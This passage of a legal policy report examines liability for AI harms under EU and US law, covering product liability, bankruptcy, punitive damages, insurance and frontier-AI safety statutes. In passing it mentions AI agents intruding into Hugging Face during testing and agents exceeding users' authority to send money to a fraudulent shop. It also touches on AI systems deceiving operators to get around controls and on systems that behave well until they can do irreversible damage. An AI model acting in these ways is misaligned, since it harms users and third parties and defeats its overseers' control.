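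Governments can also restrict the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. Article 6 limits claims to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. The exceptions for property and data depend on how people use them.

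For example, a faulty AI tool might destroy a freelance photographer's laptop, along with family pictures and pictures taken for clients. The photographer can claim the cost of restoring the family pictures, and can claim for the laptop unless it was used only for work. The directive doesn't cover the clients' pictures because it excludes data used for work. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that claimants no longer have to bear €500 of property damage themselves.

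The most important exclusion for AI is pure economic loss. It does not by itself give rise to a claim, and neither does discrimination or a violation of privacy. If hiring software wrongly rejects someone, or a trading agent loses their savings, they have to rely on other law.

### Uneven national laws

In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

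Germany has since finished in time too. The Bundestag passed its law in the week of October 5, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from December 9. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee in November backed a bill that would take effect on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria's government had not submitted a bill to parliament by December 4, Januschewsky writes.

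Delay matters because a directive binds governments, not private companies. An Austrian injured by a defective AI app in mid-December can't sue the app's maker under the directive itself. Austrian judges will have to read existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the injured person might be able to sue Austria for failing to act.

Even in countries that meet the deadline, the new rules apply only to products put on the market after December 8. An AI model already on sale by then stays under the old rules unless an update or its own learning changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

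The directive is supposed to make the law uniform, and article 3 forbids governments to be stricter or more lenient than its text. But Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed easier wording for the "excessive difficulties" test. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether they can do that.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, on the same day as the product directive. It dealt with claims based on fault, such as negligence, and covered those who use AI systems as well as those who build them. National law would still have determined what counted as fault and which losses a claimant could recover. The proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to prove in two ways.

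Under the abandoned AI liability law, a court could have ordered the developer or deployer of an AI system that the AI Act classifies as high-risk to disclose evidence, even before the injured person sued. Someone who wasn't sure whether they had a case could have found out without paying for a lawsuit. If a defendant in a later suit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

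The proposal would also have helped claimants link a defendant's fault to an AI system's output. If a company carelessly trained a system on poor data and the system then made a harmful decision, the claimant might be unable to connect the two because the system is opaque. Under article 4, the court would have presumed the connection if the claimant showed that the company had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the connection excessively difficult to prove.

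The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" between the governments and Parliament. Stanciuc reports that the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Opponents had argued that the proposal was premature, because the EU had only just revised its product liability rules and nobody yet knew what gaps would remain.

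The two texts differed greatly, which weakens that otherwise reasonable argument for waiting. Product liability doesn't apply to a company that merely uses a sound AI system carelessly, and it excludes most financial loss.

In a July 2025 study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini argued instead that fault was the wrong basis for liability and that the withdrawn proposal would have done little for victims. Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems. Victims could sue a single operator without working out which company in the supply chain had made the mistake, and that operator could then recover its costs from the others. Parliament had suggested something similar in 2020, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury.

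### A missed tumour under both texts

The texts differ in how they would treat the earlier case of the hospital's AI tool that missed a cancer after its developer had trained it on images from newer scanners. Under the product directive, the tool is a product and its developer is a manufacturer. The patient's family has to prove only that the tool lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. One missed tumour wouldn't prove that, but the court could order the developer to disclose its test results for each type of scanner. A much higher error rate on older machines would be strong evidence of a defect if it was foreseeable that hospitals would still use them. The radiologist's mistake in agreeing with the tool would not reduce the developer's liability.

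Causation is harder to prove, as it was in negligence. Suppose prompt treatment would have raised the chance of survival from 10% to 40%. Of 100 such patients treated late, 90 die, and prompt treatment would have saved 30 of them, so there is a two-thirds chance that this patient would have died anyway. But death from an untreated cancer is arguably the kind of harm that a defect in a cancer-detection tool typically causes, so under article 10 the court might presume causation and leave the developer to disprove it. A two-thirds chance might not be enough to do that in a country that requires near certainty to rebut a presumption.

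The AI Liability Directive would have offered the family less than its name suggests. They could have demanded the test records before suing and sought evidence from the hospital too. But they would have had to prove fault, and the proposal's presumption would have linked that fault only to the tool's output. The family would still have had to prove that the output caused the death. They might not even have qualified for the presumption, because a recital said there was no need to cover harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only given advice, and the developer would have argued that the decision was the radiologist's.

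### An agent that loses its user's money

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, blocks outside AI agents from logging in to customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on October 13, 2026 that letting them in was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). The bank also warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses, ActuIA reports. Its terms make customers responsible even if the agent "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it", as quoted in PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*. By late November, Citi and Bank of America had also warned customers that they could be liable for agents' mistakes (Hindustan Times, 2026, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*).

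US law may allow this. A federal statute limits how much consumers can lose through unauthorised electronic payments, and a bank's terms can't waive that limit. But the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, has said the limit may not apply when agents are involved. If a customer gives someone a card or password, payments that person makes generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. It isn't settled whether the same rule covers software. According to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, JPMorgan executive Mike Lozanoff has said it is unclear who must put things right when an agent buys something the customer didn't ask for.

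Suppose a customer in Europe asks an agent to buy a €400 bicycle, and the agent sends €4,000 to a fraudulent shop. The customer gets no compensation under the product directive. The agent is a product and may well be defective, but it injured nobody and damaged no property or data. If it had deleted the customer's family photographs, its maker would have had to pay to restore them.

The AI Liability Directive might have helped the customer, depending on the country, because it would have left national fault law to decide which losses are covered. French law generally compensates financial loss caused by carelessness, while German law mostly protects people's bodies, property and similar rights, and covers lost money only in special cases. Shopping is also not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the customer could not have used the disclosure rules and would have had to show that proof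 was excessively difficult to benefit from the presumption. Bertolini's proposal is also limited to high-risk systems.

The customer's best claim is probably for breach of contract, against the company that supplied the agent. Neither text dealt with contracts, but EU consumer law requires digital services to work as promised and restricts unfair terms. The customer might also ask the bank for a refund. EU payment law normally requires one for unauthorised payments, apart from the first €50, but the bank could argue that the customer had authorised the agent or had been grossly negligent in sharing a password.

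Companies can also prevent many such losses by limiting what AI agents can do. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers connect AI assistants to its investment platform, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. An agent with those limits could not have paid the fraudulent shop, but it would also be less useful to someone who wants it to shop unsupervised. The legal question will therefore arise again as people give agents more freedom.

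### The dispute of October 2026

The withdrawn directive came up again in a European Parliament debate on October 22, 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump, Stanciuc reports. According to Risto Uuk's account in Jahangir, other supporters of a liability law say recent incidents with AI agents have exposed gaps that leave the public and European businesses unprotected when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

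Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who considers the AI Act a full rulebook, led Parliament's work on the package that weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it. Her side argues that Europe already regulates AI heavily and needs fewer rules to compete. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, also considers the Act sufficient. The disagreement is partly within the centre-right. Axel Voss, a German member of Kokalari's political group, led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive. He sees gaps in the law and has criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act.

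The strongest reply to Kokalari is that the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, and fines under it go to public budgets. The Act can help them indirectly, because under the product directive, breaking one of the Act's mandatory safety rules can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. The two laws are therefore stronger together. But postponing the Act's rules also postpones this benefit, so the delay Kokalari helped to negotiate weakens her argument for relying on existing law.

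Van Sparrentak's comparison with an exploding phone charger also has a weakness, because from December 9 European law will treat a defective AI system that injures someone much as it treats the charger. The case for another law is stronger for harm that the directive excludes, such as the €4,000 sent to the fraudulent shop, damage to companies, and accidents during testing, before a product reaches the market. The directive does not cover the OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, both because it harmed a company and because it happened during testing.

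Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would fill few of these gaps, since it left recoverable losses to national law. A narrower statute could require companies that sell agents to compensate consumers for unauthorised purchases up to a fixed amount, as payment law already requires of banks. It could leave businesses to allocate their losses by contract where they have one, though a company hacked by a stranger's agent would need a separate claim. The Commission's first evaluation of the product directive is not due until December 2030.

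## Harms too large for a defendant to pay

The EU's revised directive bars governments from capping what a manufacturer owes, but a company still cannot pay more than it has. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives four factors for deciding when to control a danger through lawsuits and when to regulate it: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

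### Shavell's factors applied to frontier AI

Liability works better than regulation where companies know more about a risk than officials do. A regulator must learn about the risk before writing a sensible rule, and a uniform rule will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. AI developers usually know their models best, since they have run the tests and can read the logs. Their advantage is smaller for catastrophic risks. Government scientists may know more than developers do about which biological information is dangerous, and an agency that collects incident reports from every developer could notice a pattern that no single company sees.

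Some harms are more likely than others to lead to a lawsuit. A family that has lost a child and has a record of the chatbot's messages knows whom to sue. If a terrorist used an AI model to help design a virus, investigators might never learn which model it was. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $20 loss to an AI-run scam, even if a million others had lost the same amount. Class actions help with such small losses when someone can identify the culprit. If victims sue over only half the harm a company does, its incentive to prevent that harm falls by about half.

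For most activities, liability costs less to administer than regulation, because courts spend money only after an accident, while regulators have to supervise companies that may never hurt anyone. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so supervising them would cost little compared with the harm those models could cause. Mass litigation is also expensive. RAND researchers estimated in 2005 that asbestos claimants had received only about 42 cents of every dollar spent on the litigation.

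Neither liability nor regulation is reliable alone. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that regulation is weaker when regulators lack knowledge, and that liability is weaker when companies cannot pay for the harm they cause or may escape being sued. Using both is generally better, because a regulator can set a minimum standard and the threat of lawsuits can push companies with unusually dangerous products to do more.

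### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year. Removing the risk would be worth up to $1 billion a year to society, but liability alone gives the company a reason to spend at most $10 million a year on it.

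Better negligence rules wouldn't close this gap. If safety measures costing $200 million a year would halve the risk and so prevent $500 million of expected harm, the Hand formula would require them. But they would reduce the company's expected liability by at most $10 million, so the company would save money by skipping them. A court could find it negligent only after the disaster.

A larger company has a stronger incentive. One worth $500 billion would expect to pay $500 million a year, half the expected harm. But much of a technology company's value depends on the profits investors expect in the future, and a disaster would destroy that value. Shareholders usually lose no more than they paid for their shares, and a corporate group can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

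The calculation measures only the incentive from liability. Executives also care about their reputations, their freedom and their own lives, so a company might spend far more than $10 million. The 0.1% probability is an assumption, because nobody has a reliable estimate.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can become unable to pay damages without causing a catastrophe. Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

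The lawsuits over minors' deaths contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy but probably weren't its main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relying on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

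CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.ai listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million. At auction, a buyer called Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash. The sales would therefore raise at most about $45 million in cash, less than the value of the assets the company listed. A judge will consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

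How much injured users could recover from this depends on when they brought their claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the January settlement with Character Technologies and Google in *Garcia* and the related cases was at first only "in principle". The amounts are not public. If Character Technologies still owed a family money in October, the family would have to claim it alongside the other creditors, but the bankruptcy doesn't release Google from its own promises.

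A family that had not settled before the company filed for bankruptcy is in a weaker position. The filing automatically suspends lawsuits against the company. Lenders with security over its assets and the professionals running the bankruptcy get paid first, and injured people normally share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. For example, if $30 million remained and unsecured claims totaled $150 million, each creditor would receive 20 cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million claim would get $1 million. The actual share could be higher or lower. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not cover how the lawsuits will be treated.

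Claimants may not be able to sue the new owner either. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, when its bid was $10 million, also required the court to find that the bidder was not liable for earlier "user interactions". Such protection helps existing creditors by raising the sale price, but it can hurt people who discover an injury later. However, in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a similar order against General Motors customers who had not received proper notice.

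The remaining sources of payment are Google and any liability insurance the company bought. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, and much of the money went to the start-up's investors. So by the time the company went bankrupt, its creditors could not recover most of the wealth its chatbots had created. The ruling that let Garcia sue Google as a component supplier may therefore have been worth more to the families than the ruling that the app was a product.

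### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wants strict liability for AI, has also proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters after which compensation would not be feasible. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, he would have the court add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. Most American states reserve punitive damages for malicious, reckless or similarly blameworthy conduct, but Weil would allow them without it.

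The award depends on three quantities, which Weil discusses in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, C_T is the total compensation the developer could expect to pay for smaller accidents, and C_P is the compensation due to the claimant in court. In its simplest form, the formula is:

Punitive damages = C_P × N / C_T

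Suppose N, the uncompensable harm, is $1 billion a year, and there is a 5% yearly chance of a smaller accident that would cause $100 million of compensable harm. The expected compensable harm, C_T, is then 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million a year, and N is 200 times as large. If the accident happens, the punitive damages are 200 × $100 million, or $20 billion. A single claimant who suffered all the harm would receive the full amount, while ten claimants with equal losses would receive $2 billion each. Since the developer has a 5% chance each year of owing $20 billion, its expected punitive damages are $1 billion a year, equal to N.

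The formula also appears to stop developers from lowering their expected payment by preventing only the smaller accidents. If a developer cut the chance of a smaller accident from 5% to 2.5% without making a catastrophe any less likely, the award would double to $40 billion, and the expected payment would still be $1 billion.

This protection fails if the developer can't pay. The $10 billion company would go bankrupt whether it owed $20 billion or $40 billion. If it has a 5% chance of an accident each year, it expects to lose $500 million a year. Halving that chance saves it $250 million a year, even if the catastrophic risk stays the same. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could encourage companies to eliminate warning shots without doing much about catastrophic risk. He would address this by giving heavy weight to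 how closely the smaller harm is linked to the larger danger. A court would then award less for an ordinary software error than for an agent that deceived its operators.

Even so, an expected loss of $500 million is fifty times what the same company would expect to lose from the catastrophe under ordinary liability. The proposal could therefore do a lot of good even if it worked imperfectly, provided that courts could make such awards.

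The US Constitution is a serious obstacle to an award as large as Weil's. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, and Weil's would be 200 times. An award limited to nine times the compensation would be $900 million, and a 5% chance of paying it would add only $45 million a year to the developer's expected costs. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that includes nearly everyone at risk in Weil's catastrophe.

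Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris* the Court explained that only potential harm to the claimant counts. Legislation might help, because courts compare punitive awards with the civil penalties legislatures have authorised for similar conduct, but it could not remove the constitutional limits.

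The hardest number to estimate is N. One expert might put the expected uncompensable harm at $1 billion and another at $100 million, and the award would then be either $20 billion or $2 billion. Weil wants technical safety researchers to help with these estimates. But if their estimates could persuade a jury, a government could charge the developer $1 billion a year without waiting for an accident. Weil's approach has the advantage that the court would have evidence from a real failure, which officials setting a charge in advance would lack.

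There may also be no smaller accident before the large one. The proposal could still work, because a developer can respond to the prospect of an award even if no court ever makes one. But the rarer smaller accidents are, the larger the award has to be. If the yearly chance of a compensable accident were 0.5%, the formula would require an award of $200 billion, but the $10 billion company would expect to lose only $50 million a year. The formula is least useful against an AI system that behaves well until it can do irreversible damage, since such a system might never cause a smaller accident.

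Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argue that tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. He is right about the problem, but liability can solve it only if defendants have far more money than most companies do.

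### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is one way to pay for harms that a defendant can't afford. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes a framework that combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

If the law made the $10 billion company buy $100 billion of insurance, an insurer that accepted the 0.1% estimate would charge at least $100 million a year. That is at least ten times what the company would expect to pay in liability without insurance. The company would also have a reason to reduce the risk if the insurer could verify its precautions and lower the premium. But the $200 million safety programme from the earlier example would halve the risk and save only $50 million in premiums, so the company would still have no financial reason to adopt it.

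Nobody sells AI insurance on the scale of $1 trillion. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, or 0.03% of that amount, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

Insurers have begun to withdraw from smaller risks too. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability for AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. These exclusions matter most to businesses that use AI, such as the hospital with the scan-reading tool, and to the people those businesses injure.

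Insurers worry most that one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer might cover 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each might have a 1% annual chance of a total loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If every business uses the same model, there may be no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one week, totaling $10 billion. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to pay all the claims at once.

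Some insurers see a business opportunity in covering AI errors. Armilla, a start-up, began offering such cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies help with ordinary failures, and insurers may learn from the claims how to price them, but there are no claims to learn from for catastrophes that have never happened.

### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance when it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. It responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined private insurance, government backing and a cap on liability. In 1975 Congress began replacing most of the government's commitment with a pool funded by the industry, and in 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065.

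The operator of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. Across 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments provide about $16.3 billion, which is the limit on liability. Congress has promised to consider what further action is needed to compensate the public, but the act doesn't guarantee more money. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the most serious at an American commercial plant, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the limits.

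The cost of a worse accident can far exceed such limits. Japan required the operator of the Fukushima plant to hold ¥120 billion of cover, about 1% of the more than ¥10 trillion it has paid in compensation since the 2011 disaster. The operator has survived only because the government advanced the money.

Five AI developers might each agree to contribute $10 billion if any of them caused a disaster. Victims of the $1 trillion disaster would then receive $50 billion instead of $10 billion. The company responsible would still pay only $10 billion, so its expected liability would remain $10 million. The pool would improve deterrence mainly by giving the developers a reason to watch one another. They might do this effectively because they understand the technology, but they are also competitors who guard their secrets.

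A liability cap can also shield a company from damages it could pay. If a company could pay $500 billion, a scheme that limited its share to $10 billion would remove 98% of its potential liability. Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, proposed in 2024 that governments instead insure the catastrophic risk themselves and charge developers according to their estimated contribution to it. This charge could give developers a better incentive to reduce the risk than a pool with equal shares, but it requires the same estimates as Weil's formula.

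The nuclear industry relies mainly on regulation for safety, rather than on liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor, sets technical standards and can shut a plant down. Copying the Price-Anderson Act for AI without similar supervision would cap developers' liability but leave out the main protection against accidents.

### Harm in other countries

A disaster caused by an American AI model could do most of its damage abroad. Foreign victims can try to sue in the United States, but judges may send such cases to the country where the harm happened. After gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, a New York court sent the victims' claims against the parent company, Union Carbide, to India. The Indian government had sought more than $3 billion but settled for $470 million in 1989.

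Under international law, one government may have a claim against another. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a metal smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932 and $78,000 for later damage. The tribunal also ordered limits on the smelter's emissions.

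The International Court of Justice has since recognised a general duty to prevent significant environmental harm to other states, most recently in its 2025 opinion on climate change. This no-harm rule requires due diligence: a government must take reasonable steps to control dangerous activities, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs. A country whose citizens died in an AI disaster could argue that the United States had failed to supervise a company it knew to be dangerous. It would have to persuade a court that a rule developed for pollution also covers software, and then establish what reasonable supervision of AI involves.

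Enforcement is a larger problem because it usually depends on the other government's consent. Canada consented in *Trail Smelter*, but no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union after the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe.

States can create stricter duties by treaty. A 1972 convention makes a state that launches a space object liable for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and eventually accepted C$3 million. Every satellite has at least one launching state that others can usually identify. To write a similar treaty for AI, states would have to decide which of them is responsible when a company in one country builds a model, a second company retrains it elsewhere, and someone in a third country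 uses it to cause harm in a fourth.

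## Safety statutes for frontier AI developers

A company that could not pay for a disaster can still afford to test its models and report accidents. Liability gave the $10 billion company in the earlier example no financial reason to adopt a $200 million safety programme, but a legislature could require it to do so. A legislature could also demand test results before anyone is injured, whereas a court would see them only after an injured person sued.

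California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed safety laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. As of December 2026, only the Californian and European laws are in force, and they require less than that example might suggest.

### Four laws compared

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according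 to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Product liability mostly misses this period of internal use. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during testing.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version three months later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The final act also omits the outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

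Illinois restored the audits with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. But the audits and the framework requirement don't begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

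The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

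| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Model trained with over 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, plus an audit | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks |
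| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
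| Right of injured people to sue under the law | No | No | No | No |
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 | Since August 2, 2025, with fines since August 2, 2026 |

The state laws mostly make developers disclose information. None of them would require the $10 billion company to adopt the $200 million programme, because each lets the developer decide what to promise in its framework. The EU's duty to reduce risks comes closer to requiring it, but the Commission would still have to show that the company breached that duty by leaving the programme out.

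The penalties differ even more than the duties. Suppose a developer's framework promises the $2 million safety test from the negligence example, and the developer skips it. If California treats that as one violation, it can collect at most $1 million, half the cost of the test. The EU can fine a company with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million.

SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report it. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

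### Using a safety law in a lawsuit

Injured people have no right to sue under these laws, but a violation may still help them prove negligence. In most American states, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. In others, it is evidence of negligence. SB 53 also leaves existing rights and remedies intact.

The condition about the kind of harm comes from cases like *Gorris v Scott* (1874). A British law required ships to carry animals in pens to stop the spread of disease. A shipowner provided no pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the law was not meant to prevent losses in storms. A developer could make the same argument if a family relied on SB 53 after a suicide, because the statute is about incidents that hurt dozens of people.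 Proving a breach would therefore help claimants most after those large incidents, when the developer is least likely to be able to pay.

A published framework can help a claimant in more ordinary cases. Courts generally let juries see a company's safety rules as evidence of what it thought prudent and practical. They don't treat those rules as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for aiming higher than the law requires. SB 53 strengthens the claimant's position by making the framework's commitments legally binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little or write vaguely.

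An early dispute showed how much the wording of a developer's safety framework matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

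### Compliance as a defence

A developer that has obeyed a safety statute will want the court to treat its compliance as proof of reasonable care. American courts usually treat compliance, like industry custom, as evidence but not as conclusive proof. Legislatures can give it more weight. Ohio, for example, gives companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence to some claims over data breaches. Michigan went further and from 1996 to 2024 barred most suits over medicines that the federal government had approved.

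Such a defence is reasonable if the statute requires as much care as a court would. If it requires less, victims lose claims they would otherwise have won. The main frontier AI bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how the two standards can differ. Licensed evaluators would ask whether the largest developers had reduced risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A court applying negligence law would instead ask whether a further precaution was worth its cost.

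Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits a year and $4 billion of expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut that harm to $1 billion. The model passes the bill's test without the precaution, because $10 billion is more than $4 billion. Under the Hand formula, the developer is negligent if it skips the precaution, because spending $1 billion would have prevented $3 billion of harm. If passing the federal test were a complete defence, people injured by the model would be worse off than they would be without the bill.

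The bill doesn't appear to go that far. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, lists no compliance defence for developers. But the bill would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the claimant proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the evaluator's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would accept the work. Evaluators also have little money compared with developers, so victims would lose little compensation. The larger drawback is that a careless evaluator would risk only the loss of its licence.

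The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 but which has not passed, would shield AI developers from many suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish certain technical information. Under the bill, the family in the missed tumour case might have no claim against the developer, even if the developer had carelessly failed to test the tool on older scanners. The family would have to prove that the hospital or the radiologist was careless, and, as Selbst argued, a radiologist who relies on a usually accurate tool may have acted reasonably. The published information could help hospitals choose better tools, but it is poor compensation for a lost claim.

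### The attempt to override state laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stayed in force. The order also did not stop anyone from suing a developer for negligence.

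The White House then recommended in March 2026 that Congress set a national standard to replace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

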